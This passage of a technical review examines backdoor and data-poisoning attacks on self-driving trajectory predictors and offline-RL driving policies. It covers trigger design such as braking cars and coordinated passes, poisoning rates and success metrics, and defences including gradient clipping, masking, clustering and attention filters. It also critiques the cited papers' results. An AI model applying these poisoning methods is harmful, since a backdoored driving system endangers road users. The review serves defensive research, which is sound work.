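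The limit is one metre because a car 1.7 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.7 metres wide, has one metre of space on each side. The limit for tCA is stricter because it should reflect whether an owner would notice the attack. However, ADE and FDE measure distance in any direction, so a forecast that puts a car a metre too far along its own lane has the same error as one that puts it a metre to the side, at the edge of the next lane.

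Suppose the clean model's error on a scene is 0.7 metres and the backdoored model's is 1.1 metres. The difference is 0.4 metres, so the scene counts towards tCA. With the trigger, the errors might be 0.9 and 3.6 metres. The difference is then 2.7 metres, so the attack counts as successful.

The paper is unclear about whether the errors in triggered scenes are distances from the recorded path or from the attacker's. The results make sense only if the recorded path is the reference. If it were the attacker's path, a model with a working backdoor would have a lower error than the clean model, and tASR would be close to zero. A high tASR therefore doesn't show that forecasts followed the attacker's path.

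Subtracting the clean model's error removes any damage that the trigger does on its own, but not general damage from the poisoning. A model whose forecasts were always 1.5 metres worse than the clean model's, with or without the trigger, would have a tASR of 100%. Its tCA would be 0%, so the two scores need to be read together. However, tCA does not measure how large the errors are in the scenes that exceed its limit.

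### Results for six models

The tests covered the models PGP and LaPred on nuScenes, and HiVT, TNT, MMTransformer and LaneGCN on Argoverse. The surrogate always had a different design from the victim model. The poisoning rate was 5%, or about 1,600 of the 32,000 training sequences in nuScenes and 10,300 of the 206,000 in Argoverse.

The table gives the average displacement errors in metres and the tCA and tASR based on them. Each Argoverse model was tested with three surrogates, and the table shows the results for the one that produced the highest tASR.

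| Victim model | Surrogate | Clean model, no trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger | tCA | tASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaPred | PGP | 1.22 | 1.47 | 2.98 | 89.1% | 77.0% |
| PGP | LaPred | 0.94 | 1.06 | 2.67 | 91.0% | 74.2% |
| HiVT | MMTransformer | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.67 | 95.3% | 91.1% |
| TNT | MMTransformer | 0.95 | 1.14 | 3.61 | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| MMTransformer | LaneGCN | 0.70 | 1.49 | 3.05 | 82.4% | 80.0% |
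| LaneGCN | TNT | 0.71 | 1.12 | 2.92 | 86.5% | 89.2% |

The result is clearest for HiVT, whose average error rose by only 9 centimetres without the trigger but by about three metres with it. The researchers describe the attack as unnoticeable for all six models, but this is hard to accept for MMTransformer, whose error on ordinary scenes more than doubled. An owner who knew how well a clean version performed would probably suspect a problem.

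The reported errors also don't separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the trigger itself. The paper uses the clean model's error on triggered scenes to calculate tASR but doesn't list it. The same odd path could cause some of HiVT's 3.67-metre error in any model.

On nuScenes, the attack looks stronger at the end of the forecast than over its whole length. Measured by FDE, the tASR was 93.1% for LaPred and 83.5% for PGP. A small early error can grow past a metre over a six-second forecast.

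The choice of surrogate affected TNT far more than HiVT, whose tASR stayed at about 91% with all three. When HiVT was the surrogate, TNT's average error without the trigger rose from 0.95 to 2.09 metres, and its tCA was only 73.2%. The trigger then raised the error to 2.83 metres, an average increase of 0.74 metres. This is less than the one-metre limit, yet the tASR was still 88.2%. The poisoning had made TNT worse at forecasting in general, which probably accounts for most of this apparent success.

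The attack works better when the attacker knows the victim model's design. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues repeated it using a surrogate with the same design as the victim but different settings and random starting values. Against HiVT, tCA rose to 97.9% and tASR to 96.2%. Against MMTransformer, tCA rose to 89.4% and tASR to 85.9%, from 84.2% and 78.6% with HiVT as the surrogate.

### Less data and different maps

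An attacker may be able to reach only part of a dataset. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested this case by limiting the attacker to a random selection of the training scenes. They used HiVT as the surrogate for attacking MMTransformer, and MMTransformer as the surrogate for attacking HiVT.

| Scenes the attacker could access | HiVT, tCA | HiVT, tASR | MMTransformer, tCA | MMTransformer, tASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
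| 100% | 95.3% | 91.1% | 84.2% | 78.6% |
| 80% | 93.6% | 90.9% | 78.2% | 79.7% |
| 50% | 83.3% | 86.1% | 70.6% | 72.4% |

With half the data, the attack remained about as harmful but became easier to notice. HiVT's tASR fell by 5 points and its tCA by 12. The researchers explain that the procedure optimises the attack's effect, not its stealth. An attacker with limited access could therefore still do damage, but the model might be less likely to pass its owner's checks.

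The models in these tests receive the map as a set of lanes, each described by a list of points. Other models receive it as an overhead image of the road. To test whether the attack transfers to them, the researchers designed poisoned scenes with PGP, which uses lists of points, and trained two image-based models on them, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer. They report high tCA and tASR for both at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. This is plausible because a bent lane also appears bent in an image. As with the other models, higher poisoning rates made the attack more successful and ordinary forecasts worse.

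### Identical results from two experiments

Two of the experiments in the preprint have suspiciously similar results. One varied the number of attacking cars from one to four, using the cars nearest to the self-driving car. The other varied the poisoning rate from 5% to 50%. The tASR values are the same to two decimal places for every model:

| Attacking cars in one experiment | Poisoning rate in the other | HiVT | TNT | MMTransformer | LaneGCN |
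|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 91.11% | 90.74% | 79.99% | 89.24% |
| 2 | 10% | 94.29% | 92.65% | 80.07% | 90.37% |
| 3 | 20% | 95.47% | 95.78% | 84.63% | 91.58% |
| 4 | 50% | 98.02% | 96.22% | 87.27% | 93.23% |

The first row should match, because one car at a rate of 5% is the standard setting in both experiments. The other twelve values come from different attacks and are very unlikely to agree by chance. Someone most likely copied one set of results into the wrong table. The supplement to the CVPR paper repeats HiVT's standard scores of 95.30% and 91.11%, but it has no results for the number of cars or the poisoning rate, so it doesn't show which set is genuine.

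This doesn't affect the 5% results, but it means the figures can't support both of the claims based on them, that more attacking cars make the attack stronger and that more poison does. The claim about poison has some independent support, because tASR also rose with the poisoning rate in the preprint's tests on randomly chosen scenes. For HiVT, it rose from 86.1% at a poisoning rate of 5% to 95.9% at 50%.

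In the experiment with four cars, tCA was 73.1% for TNT and 69.2% for LaneGCN. In the experiment with a 50% poisoning rate, it was about 71% for TNT and 42.1% for LaneGCN. Adding cars or raising the poisoning rate therefore seems to make the attack much easier to notice, whether or not it makes the attack more successful.

The supplement also appears to mix up its results. In a test of different distance limits, it lists a tCA of 91.11% and a tASR of 95.30% for HiVT at the standard limits, the reverse of the main results. Swapping the labels wouldn't fix this, because the tCA column rises as its limit is loosened and the tASR column falls as its limit is made stricter, as they should. If these trends are right, tightening the tCA limit from 0.5 to 0.25 metres lowers tCA by 6.6 points, and raising the tASR limit from one metre to two lowers tASR by 6.1 points. The attack on HiVT would then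 not depend much on the exact limits.

The same reversal affects a test in which Pourkeshavarz and colleagues added random noise to the test scenes, based on the typical variation of paths in Argoverse. The reported tASR fell from 95.30% to 90.46%, and tCA from 91.11% to 83.37%. Inaccurate measurements of the attacking car's position would therefore weaken the attack only slightly. No real driver tried to reproduce the trigger on a road in the test.

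### Defences during training

The main defence in the study limits how much any unusual scene can change the model. At each training step, it clips gradients that look abnormally large and adds random noise to them. The defence had only a small effect on the attack, even though it should work well against an attacker who deliberately chooses scenes with large gradients.

| Victim model | tCA, no defence | tCA, clipping and noise | tASR, no defence | tASR, clipping and noise |
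|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 95.30% | 93.33% | 91.11% | 88.52% |
| MMTransformer | 84.21% | 81.62% | 78.55% | 73.98% |

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues believe the defence fails because the bent lanes are rare but realistic, so the poisoned scenes don't produce abnormal-looking gradients. They took the clipping and noise values from earlier work and reported the best result. Stronger settings might stop more attacks, but they would probably also worsen ordinary forecasts, and tCA had already fallen by two to three points.

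Another option is to smooth the recorded paths before training, which removes sudden changes in a car's movement. The supplement reports tests of this on HiVT, with and without the lane disguise, and gives the errors in metres.

| Training data | Error, no trigger | Error, trigger | tCA | tASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised poison, no smoothing | 0.75 | 3.67 | 95.3% | 91.1% |
| Disguised poison, smoothing | 2.18 | 2.94 | 74.2% | 88.4% |
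| Undisguised poison, smoothing | 2.41 | 2.61 | 70.7% | 64.1% |

The researchers conclude that smoothing doesn't work, because tASR fell by less than three points when the attacker used the disguise. They attribute most of the 21-point fall in tCA to the smoothing itself, which raised a clean model's error by 18%. But a relative increase in error can't be subtracted from a fall in percentage points. Smoothing raised the clean model's error from 0.66 to 0.78 metres, while the backdoored model's error on ordinary scenes reached 2.18 metres. Few owners would deploy a model with an error that large, so smoothing may stop the attack by making it obvious.

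The last row also suggests that tASR may overstate the trigger's effect. Without the disguise, the trigger added only 0.20 metres to the average error, yet 64.1% of attacks counted as successful. Nearly all of those successes must come from damage present without the trigger, unless the trigger made many forecasts worse and many others better.

This test is the only direct comparison of poison with and without the disguise, and it covers only smoothed data. It suggests that the disguise helps the attack survive smoothing. It doesn't show how much the disguise helps or hurts the attack when the victim uses no smoothing.

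Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also looked for traces of the backdoor inside AgentFormer. They plotted the model's internal representations of clean and poisoned scenes in two dimensions, and the two kinds overlapped. They conclude that a defender searching for separate clusters would find none. The plot is weak evidence for this, because reducing many dimensions to two can hide a difference that a detector could still use.

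All these defences work before or during training, when the trigger may not be visible, but the trigger has to be visible on the road for the attack to work. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models with Backdoors* proposes a filter that runs while the car is driving. It calculates how much weight each nearby road user has in the forecast for the target car and removes any with an abnormally high weight. The filter reportedly lowers attack success without making forecasts on clean data less accurate. If the attacking car in the CVPR attack also receives an abnormally high weight, the filter could remove it from the input even if the bent lanes hid the poison in the training data.

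## Trajectory prediction triggered by a braking car

The attack that bends lanes on the map needs a long optimisation on a surrogate model. Messaoud and colleagues tested the simpler attack from the opening example, in which the attacker edits the training scenes directly. With 5% of the scenes poisoned, a car braking behind the target car made the model predict that the target would brake too. The evidence that the attack can make the model predict a false turn is weaker. As a defence, they recommend grouping similar scenes before a person inspects them, but this may take more work than inspecting scenes at random.

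The victim model was Autobot, which combines information across time and between road users using attention, a mechanism that weights each part of the input. Messaoud and colleagues trained it on the nuScenes recordings from Boston and Singapore. On this dataset, a poisoning rate of 5% again means about 1,600 altered scenes. When a clean Autobot made a single forecast per car, its ADE was 3.5 metres and its FDE 7.8 metres.

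### Four kinds of trigger and two false futures

Messaoud and colleagues divide triggers for traffic into four kinds:

- A spatial trigger is a car in a particular place. In the tests, the attacker inserted a car about 25 metres ahead of the target or 25 metres behind it, following the lane.
- A temporal trigger is a manoeuvre, wherever the car happens to be. One was hard braking. The other was a fixed pattern of slowing down, speeding up and slowing down again, which is rare in nuScenes.
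- A behavioural trigger is a relation between cars. The attacker inserted a car that copied the movements of another car in the scene.
- A composite trigger combines several of these. The main one was a car that brakes in a set position relative to the target.

A trigger could also be part of the map, such as a certain type of crossing. The researchers left this for later work because models represent maps in different ways.

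The attack has two target behaviours. In the braking version, the false future keeps the target car on the route it really took but slows it down. In the turning version, the car keeps its forward progress but drifts to the right. Most recorded paths in nuScenes are straight, so both behaviours differ clearly from what the model would normally predict.

### Braking to a stop in two seconds

The braking trigger assumes constant deceleration, as when friction slows a sliding car. If a car starts at speed v₀ and stops after a time t′, its speed falls in a straight line:

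$$v(t)=v_0\left(1-\frac{t}{t'}\right)$$

Integrating the speed gives the distance covered by time t:

$$x(t)=\int_0^t v_0\left(1-\frac{s}{t'}\right)ds=v_0\left(t-\frac{t^2}{2t'}\right)$$

Messaoud and colleagues set t′ to two seconds, the length of the history the model receives. A car with an initial speed of 10 metres per second then travels 10t − 2.5t² metres in t seconds.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance while braking (m) | Distance at constant speed (m) |
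|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 9.4 | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The deceleration is 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration due to gravity, which is hard braking but easily achievable in an ordinary car. Because the stopping time is fixed, faster cars have to brake harder. A car at 20 metres per second would need 10 metres per second squared, which ordinary tyres usually can't deliver even on a dry road. The trigger is therefore practical at city speeds but not on a motorway.

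Timing may also limit the attack. A self-driving car updates its forecasts several times a second, and the braking exactly fills the two-second history only when the attacker's car stops. Half a second later, the history contains 1.5 seconds of braking and half a second of standing still. The experiments scored each forecast separately, so they don't show how long the false prediction would last on the road. If it disappeared almost immediately, a planner might not react much.

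### Why position or braking alone worked poorly

The researchers first tested each trigger with braking as the target behaviour. In triggered test scenes, they measured the distance between the forecast and the attacker's braking path, so a low error means the attack worked. Judging by the paper's figures, a clean model would be about 8.4 metres off by this measure. The table gives average displacement error (ADE) in metres.

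| Trigger | Error from attacker's path, 10% poisoned | Error from attacker's path, 30% poisoned | Error on ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 25 m ahead | 5.6 | About 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Car 25 m behind | 5.9 | About 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Braking car, random position | Over 6.4 | 4.1 | 5.2 (at 30%) |
| Slow–fast–slow pattern, random position | Not given | 2.9 | 3.8 (at 30%) |
| Car copying another | 2.9 | 2.4 | Within 0.05 of the clean model (at 10%) |

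A car's position is a poor trigger because ordinary traffic contains many cars in that position. Suppose an attacker poisons 50 scenes out of 1,000. Of the other 950, one in ten has a car 25 metres behind the target and one in fifty has a car braking hard nearby, with the two events occurring independently.

| What the model can look for | Clean scenes that match | Poisoned scenes that match | Share of matches with the false future |
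|---|---|---|---|
| A car 25 m behind | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| A car braking hard | 19 | 50 | 72% |
| A car 25 m behind, braking hard | 2 | 50 | 96% |

If the model relies only on position to detect the trigger, about two thirds of the matching training scenes have normal driving as the target. Its predictions then fall between normal driving and the attacker's target, so it performs worse both with and without the trigger. Any driver who happened to be in that position could also activate the backdoor by accident.

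Braking at a random position did even worse in the experiment, although this example suggests it should be less ambiguous. The model has to recognise the manoeuvre anywhere around the target, and the braking path changes shape with the car's initial speed. At a poisoning rate of 30%, the error on ordinary scenes rose to 5.2 metres, so the model had probably begun to predict braking where there was no trigger.

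The slow–fast–slow pattern worked better at the same rate. It also appeared at random positions, but it had a fixed shape and was rarer, and the experiment doesn't show how much each of those two advantages contributed. An attacker using it would have to drive at particular speeds.

The most effective trigger in the table was one car copying another. Messaoud and colleagues didn't pursue it because the attacker would need to coordinate two cars in real traffic.

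### Braking in the right place

The composite trigger worked about as well as the copying car, and one driver can perform it. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the distance between the model's forecasts and the attacker's braking path was already similar to the model's error on ordinary scenes. This is strong evidence that the target behaviour appeared, since a clean model's forecasts would be more than twice as far from that path.

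The researchers also measured, in metres, how far the trigger pushed forecasts from the car's actual path, again at 5%.

| Target behaviour | ADE, no trigger | ADE, trigger | FDE, no trigger | FDE, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 3.5 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 16.4 |
| Turning right | 3.5 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.7 |

With the braking target, the average error almost doubled. A forecast that followed the attacker's path perfectly would probably have been about 8 metres off, so the attack achieved most of what it could. With the turning target, the error rose by only 1.1 metres. The paper reports that triggered forecasts were about as close to the turning path as ordinary forecasts are to the true path, so they may have been only slightly nearer to the attacker's path than to the real one. Because these are averages, it is unclear whether the attack shifted every forecast a little or some of them a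 lot.

Messaoud and colleagues report that the attack raised average error on ordinary scenes by less than one metre. The baseline error was 3.5 metres, so the increase could be as much as 28%. An owner who had trained a clean version of the model on the same data might notice an increase near the top of that range.

Even when every training scene was poisoned, the forecasts never matched the attacker's path exactly. ADE and FDE both stayed above two metres for the braking target, and ADE barely fell below the clean model's error for the turn. The researchers suggest that the attacker's paths are hard to predict because they depend on each car's initial speed and route. This would also explain why the turn was harder to predict. Braking removes most of the uncertainty about how far a car will travel, but the turn leaves it because it changes only the car's sideways movement.

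The backdoor also worked when Autobot predicted five paths per car. Messaoud and colleagues plotted one randomly chosen scene for each target behaviour, using models trained on 30% poisoned data. When the trigger appeared, all the predicted paths became shorter and closer together in the braking scene, and all turned towards the attacker's path in the turning scene. A planner would have had no correct path to fall back on in either scene, but two scenes are too few to show how often this happens.

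### Why a car behind can control the forecast

The trigger car in these plots was behind the target. Drivers respond mainly to what is ahead of them, so a car braking 25 metres behind should hardly affect where the target goes. But the model is trained only to forecast accurately, not to identify which cars influence each other, and in the poisoned scenes the rear car's braking predicts the target's future very well.

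Models pick up such irrelevant connections even without an attacker. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people review each recording in a set from Waymo's self-driving cars and mark every road user that might have influenced the self-driving car. The researchers counted a road user as relevant if at least one labeller had marked it, and on average only 13% of road users met this standard.

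They then deleted all the irrelevant road users and had several models forecast the self-driving car's path again. Its true path stayed the same, so a model that understood the scene should have given nearly the same forecast. Instead, the best-of-six error changed by 0.07 to 0.23 metres on average, or 25% to 38% of its original value. The change was tiny in most scenes but exceeded a metre in a few. (The researchers averaged the size of the changes regardless of direction, because deleting cars often improved a forecast.)

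A backdoor exploits the same weakness more deliberately. A car behind the target may suit the attacker better than one in front. When the car ahead brakes, the target often has to brake too, so the model has already learned to predict a response that a false turn would contradict. The model has learned little connection between a car braking behind the target and what the target does next, so the attacker can pair this trigger with almost any future trajectory. A car braking behind the target also doesn't risk being hit by it.

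*Curb Your Attention* (2024) tries to correct this weakness by estimating which road users influence each other and steering the model's attention towards those. It tests the method by deleting irrelevant road users, as Roelofs and colleagues did. A backdoor would be a harder test because the network that estimates influence, if it is also trained on poisoned scenes, may learn to treat the car behind as relevant.

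### Off-road checks expose the turn

Messaoud and colleagues tested three defences against the composite triggers. The simplest checks recorded futures against the map to find cars that leave the road.

| Poisoning rate | Off-road paths, turning target | Off-road paths, braking target |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 9% | 4% |
| 30% | About 17% | 3% |

If the clean scenes keep their normal off-road rate of 5%, about 45% of the false turns leave the road in both poisoned datasets. The off-road check can't detect false braking, because a car that travels less far is less likely to leave its lane.

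An attacker who knew about the check could still use the turn by poisoning only scenes where the false turn stays on the road. By the same estimate, more than half of the false turns do. The attacker could also alter the map so that the road follows the false path, as Pourkeshavarz and colleagues did.

### Hiding part of the training data

The second defence hides some of the past movements during training so that the model can't rely on them too heavily. The table shows how three versions changed ADE, in metres. A higher error relative to the attacker's path means a weaker attack.

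| Hidden during training | Clean model, ordinary scenes | Error from attacker's path, 10% poisoned | Error from attacker's path, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past positions except the last | +0.02 | +2 | +0.3 |
| A random half of the past positions | +0.5 | +0.5 | Changed by 0.1 |
| Each car other than the target, with a 75% chance | About +0.1 | Rose to 7.5 | +0.8 |

Keeping only the last position removes the braking from the data and leaves the model with just the car's location. This made the attack much weaker at 10%, but it still worked at 30%, much like the spatial triggers. Hiding half the positions had little effect, because a few points are enough to show that a car is slowing down.

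Hiding whole cars was the most effective defense. It leaves the trigger car visible in only a quarter of the poisoned scenes, so at a poisoning rate of 10%, only 2.5% of the data links the trigger to the false future. In another 7.5%, the trigger car is hidden and the target brakes for no visible reason.

Messaoud and colleagues conclude that masking doesn't remove the threat. This is true at a 30% poisoning rate, but it understates how well masking worked at 10%, where the masked model's predictions were only about a metre closer to the attacker's path than those of a model that had never encountered the trigger. They don't report figures for masking at 5%, the rate they use for their main claim, though the attack would probably be even weaker there. Roelofs and colleagues found that randomly removing irrelevant cars during training made clean models more robust, so such masking may be worth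 using even when nobody suspects an attack.

### How many scenes a person has to inspect

The third defence reduces the number of scenes a person has to check. It groups the recorded futures with k-means, which divides data into a chosen number of clusters of similar items, and the person then inspects some scenes from each cluster. If a share q of a cluster is poisoned, the chance of missing the poison in n randomly chosen scenes is (1 − q)ⁿ. When half the cluster is poisoned, seven scenes bring this below 1%, because 0.5⁷ is about 0.008.

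Messaoud and colleagues applied this to 9,041 scenes. They report that a person would need to inspect fewer than 200 in total for a 99% chance of finding at least one poisoned scene, even at a poisoning rate of 5%. They call clustering a promising way to support manual inspection.

However, the same formula works without any clustering. If a person picks scenes at random from a dataset with 5% poison, the chance of missing all the poisoned ones after 90 scenes is

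$$(1-0.05)^{90}\approx 0.0099$$

So 90 random scenes are enough for a 99% chance. At a poisoning rate of 10% it takes 44 scenes, and at 30% it takes 13. An upper limit of 200 is therefore not evidence that clustering saves work.

Clustering could help if it gathered the poisoned scenes together. Suppose it divides 1,000 scenes into ten equal clusters and puts all 50 poisoned scenes in one of them. Checking seven scenes from that cluster would be enough, since half of it is poisoned. But the defender doesn't know which cluster it is, so they have to check seven from each, or 70 in total. Even this nearly perfect sorting saves only 20 inspections, and the saving could disappear if the poisoned scenes were spread over several clusters. The calculation also requires the poisoned share of each cluster, which the defender doesn't know.

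Messaoud and colleagues later reached a similar view. In the abstract of a May 2024 version for the Swiss Transport Research Conference, they report that off-road checks, masking and clustering all fail to beat manual inspection of random samples. They still recommend clustering and off-road checks in the conclusion, which is apparently unchanged from the earlier text.

For the turning target, the off-road check might do better than random inspection. If 45% of false turns leave the road and 5% of ordinary paths do, then at a poisoning rate of 5% about a third of all off-road scenes are poisoned. Inspecting about 12 of those scenes would give a 99% chance of finding at least one poisoned scene. This doesn't help with the braking target, or against an attacker who avoids off-road turns.

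These numbers are correct only if a person can recognise a poisoned scene on sight, which is probably the harder task. In the braking version, two cars slow down on the same street, as cars routinely do at red lights. If an inspector recognised only one poisoned scene in five, the chance of finding poison in a random scene would fall from 5% to 1%, and the inspections needed would rise from 90 to 459.

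An inspector might be more likely to notice the trigger by comparing scenes than by checking each one alone. A random sample of 90 would contain four or five poisoned scenes on average, and a car stopping in exactly two seconds at the same distance behind the target would look odd if it appeared in several of them. The 2024 version adds random noise to the triggers to allow for imprecise driving, which would also make the repetition less obvious. After finding one poisoned scene, the defender would still have to work out the pattern and find the other 1,600 or so, or discard the dataset.

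### Removing the car with too much influence

The later journal version, *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models with Backdoors*, appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems* in 2025. It extends the experiments to a second model, Wayformer, and a second dataset, Argoverse 2, and again finds that poisoning 5% of the training data is enough to implant the backdoor. Its main addition is the attention filter mentioned earlier, which can be used without first finding the poisoned data.

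The filter turns each car's past movement into a list of numbers and compares it with the target's to get a score. In standard attention, the scores sⱼ become weights that add up to 1:

$$w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

If three neighbouring cars have scores of 1, 1 and 3, their weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, so the third car dominates the forecast. With a limit of 0.7, the filter would remove that car, and the other two would have weights of 0.5 each. A trigger car should have a similarly high weight, because a backdoor works by letting one car override everything else in the scene.

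The filter reportedly worked at junctions and roundabouts and on multi-lane roads. It is more promising than the earlier defences because it could work against both false turns and false braking and needs no manual inspection.

A car can also have a high weight for a good reason. A car that cuts in just ahead of the target should dominate the forecast, and removing it could hide the most important car in the scene. The unchanged average accuracy on clean data might not reveal this. If most neighbouring cars are irrelevant, as in the Waymo recordings, deleting the wrong one will usually do no harm, and the few serious errors may barely affect the mean. A better test would measure accuracy separately in scenes where one car determines what another does next.

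An attacker might also avoid the filter by spreading the trigger over several cars so that none has an unusually high weight. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* uses coordinated cars to trigger a backdoor in a driving policy. The journal version includes coordinated triggers among its four types, but a trigger designed to keep every weight low would be a harder test of the filter.

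## Driving policies triggered by the coordinated movement of several cars

A false forecast does harm only if the car's planner reacts badly to it. An attacker can avoid this uncertainty by poisoning the policy that drives the car. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (NeurIPS 2025), the trigger is a manoeuvre by two other cars, such as passing the victim on both sides at once. With the learning method used in most of the tests, this trigger made the poisoned car fail every simulated trip. However, the attacker has to alter recorded actions and rewards, which the data-labelling companies named in the paper would rarely handle. The policy also probably responds to the positions of the two cars rather than the movements that led to them.

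### From the trigger straight to the steering

The 2025 attack targets a single network that receives a description of the surroundings and outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for throttle or brake. If the trigger makes the second number −1, the car brakes at full force. No separate planner checks the command against a map or a forecast. A developer could add such a check, but the study doesn't test one.

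This design also makes the harm easier to measure, because the researchers can run a whole trip and record whether the car arrives. They used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with an easy, a medium and a hard map. The harder maps include crossroads and roundabouts. They ran 100 trips per test and counted a trip as failed if the car didn't reach its destination.

The 2025 paper's new element is a trigger that requires several cars to coordinate. Its claim to be the first to show that backdoors triggered by vehicle movements are practical against this kind of driving system is too broad. Yu and Liu (2022), in *Don't Watch Me*, had already backdoored driving policies so that one nearby car could trigger them by driving in a certain way, and reported attack success above 98.5%. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Spatiotemporal Backdoor Attack Against Behavior-Oriented Decision Makers in Metaverse*,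 reported similar success with less than a 1% change in ordinary performance.

### Scoring two cars that pass together

Temporal logic is a formal language for conditions that must hold at certain times. The attacker uses it to check whether a set of simulated paths counts as the trigger. Each condition concerns one car, a region of the road and a time window:

- "Reach" requires the car to be in the region at some moment in the window.
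- "Avoid" requires it to stay out for the whole window.
- "Stay" requires it to be inside for the whole window.

A score measures how nearly a path meets a condition. Let mₜ be the car's distance inside the region's edge at time t, with a negative value if the car is outside. The usual scores are

$$\text{Reach}=\max_t m_t\qquad \text{Avoid}=-\max_t m_t\qquad \text{Stay}=\min_t m_t$$

A positive score means that the path meets the condition. If several conditions must hold together, the lowest score counts.

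Suppose the attacker wants two cars to pass the victim, one on each side. At some point between seconds 4 and 6, each car has to reach a one-metre-wide square slightly ahead of the victim in the neighbouring lane. The squares move with the victim, and both cars travel 5 metres per second faster than it does.

| Second | Left car's position | Left car's mₜ | Right car's position | Right car's mₜ |
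|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.8 m short of the centre | −4.3 | 13 m short | −12.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 m past it | 0.3 | 8 m short | −7.5 |
| 6 | 5.2 m past it | −4.7 | 3 m short | −2.5 |

The left car scores 0.3 for "reach" and the right car −2.5, so the pair scores −2.5 and fails. The left car's path would score −0.3 for "avoid", because it entered the square, and −4.7 for "stay", because it soon left. If the right car starts 8 metres further forward, it is in the centre of its square at second 5 and scores 0.5, so the pair scores 0.3 and passes. Starting only 3 metres further forward would also work, but the right car would pass a second after the left one. To make the cars pass at the same moment, the attacker has to narrow the window.

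The attacker generates these paths in a simulator, where simple driving rules keep each car in its lane at a safe distance and let it overtake when there is a gap. A program picks starting positions and speeds, runs the simulation and scores the result. If the score isn't positive, it changes the positions and speeds at random and tries again. Because the cars follow the driving rules, the resulting paths are drivable, at least in the simulator. The published algorithm uses only "reach" conditions, so the study doesn't test whether "avoid" and "stay" would make better triggers.

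### Changing both the action and the reward

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded trips, without letting it try out actions for itself. Each record contains a state s (what the car sensed), an action a and a reward r. The attacker adds records in which all three serve the attack:

$$(s,\,a,\,r)\;\longrightarrow\;(s',\,a',\,r')$$

Here s′ is a state recorded while the attacking cars perform the trigger, a′ is the target action, and r′ is a false reward equal to half the maximum final reward. For example, the action in a normal record might be (0, 0.3), which is driving straight with gentle throttle, and the poisoned version replaces it with (0, −1), which is full braking.

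MetaDrive normally gives the car a point for each metre of progress, deducts 5 for hitting another vehicle and deducts 10 for leaving the road. A method that learns from rewards would learn from unaltered records to avoid swerving off the road. The false reward makes the swerve appear worthwhile. If the method only imitates recorded actions, the attack needs to alter only the action.

### Teaching the car to ignore a single passing car

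Poisoned records alone produce a policy that is triggered too easily. When the researchers trained a policy with two cars passing together as the trigger, it also performed the target action when only one car passed. The two situations give the policy similar inputs, and the poisoned records do not penalise it for treating them the same way.

Their remedy is negative training, which adds recordings of similar manoeuvres in which the victim keeps driving correctly. Suppose 100 poisoned recordings show cars passing on both sides, followed by a left turn. A policy could fit them all with the rule "turn left when a car passes on the left". Negative training might add 50 recordings with a car only on the left and 50 with a car only on the right, all with normal driving. The simple rule is then wrong in the 50 recordings with a car only on the left, while the rule "turn left when cars pass on both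 sides" fits all 200, so training favours it. The matched conversations used to train the threshold backdoor in language models served the same purpose.

The researchers compared agents trained with and without the extra recordings by exposing them to near misses. The table shows how many trips failed. It groups the two harder maps together because the paper's tables are inconsistent about which is medium and which is hard.

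| Intended trigger | Easy map, without negative training | Easy map, with it | Harder maps, without it | Harder maps, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars pass on both sides | 100% | 0% | 100% and 100% | 9% and 11% |
| One car passes, another overtakes | 89% | 0% | 82% and 78% | 13% and 10% |

Negative training almost eliminated these false activations without weakening the response to the real trigger. However, the near misses in the test seem to start from the same positions and speeds as those in the extra training recordings. The agents trained on those recordings had therefore already learned what to do in those situations, and the result may not extend to other kinds of near misses.

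It is also unclear how closely these near misses resembled the trigger. The program keeps a manoeuvre for negative training only if its score is −15 or lower, so it discards manoeuvres that narrowly fail to qualify as the trigger. The printed algorithm requires every attacking car to score below −15. Taken literally, this would exclude the most important near miss, in which one car passes perfectly and the other is far behind.

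The cut-off of −15 is a compromise. At −10, which admits manoeuvres closer to the trigger, failures in response to the real trigger fell from 100% to 91% when cars passed on both sides, and from 90% to 79% for a more complex trigger. The researchers suggest that the policy has difficulty when two almost identical scenes call for different actions.

### What the policy can sense

The researchers call the system end-to-end, a term for driving systems that turn raw sensor data directly into commands. But the policy in their experiments receives 259 numbers from the simulator instead of camera images or lidar point clouds. These numbers give the car's own speed, heading and steering, directions to the next points on its route, and distances to objects within 50 metres. A car on a real road would first have to detect the attacking cars, one of which might be hidden or badly measured. In the closest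 test to this, the researchers set 5% of the distance readings to zero to imitate fog. With the trigger, 89% of trips still failed, compared with 39% without it.

The list describes only one moment. Most of the learning methods in the study choose an action from the current state alone, so they can't distinguish a car that has just overtaken from one that has been ahead for a minute. A policy trained with one of these methods would therefore learn to respond to an arrangement of cars, although the attacker defined the trigger as a movement over time.

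This would also explain why the backdoor responded to cars passing at anything from 25 to 80 miles per hour, although the researchers tried to limit it to 60. Adding near-miss examples at other speeds didn't help. The list contains no speeds for other cars, so a policy without memory has no direct way to distinguish a fast pass from a slow one. By the same reasoning, a victim that catches up with two slower cars, one in each neighbouring lane, might activate the backdoor even though no car has passed it. The study doesn't test this case.

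### Six combinations and five learning methods

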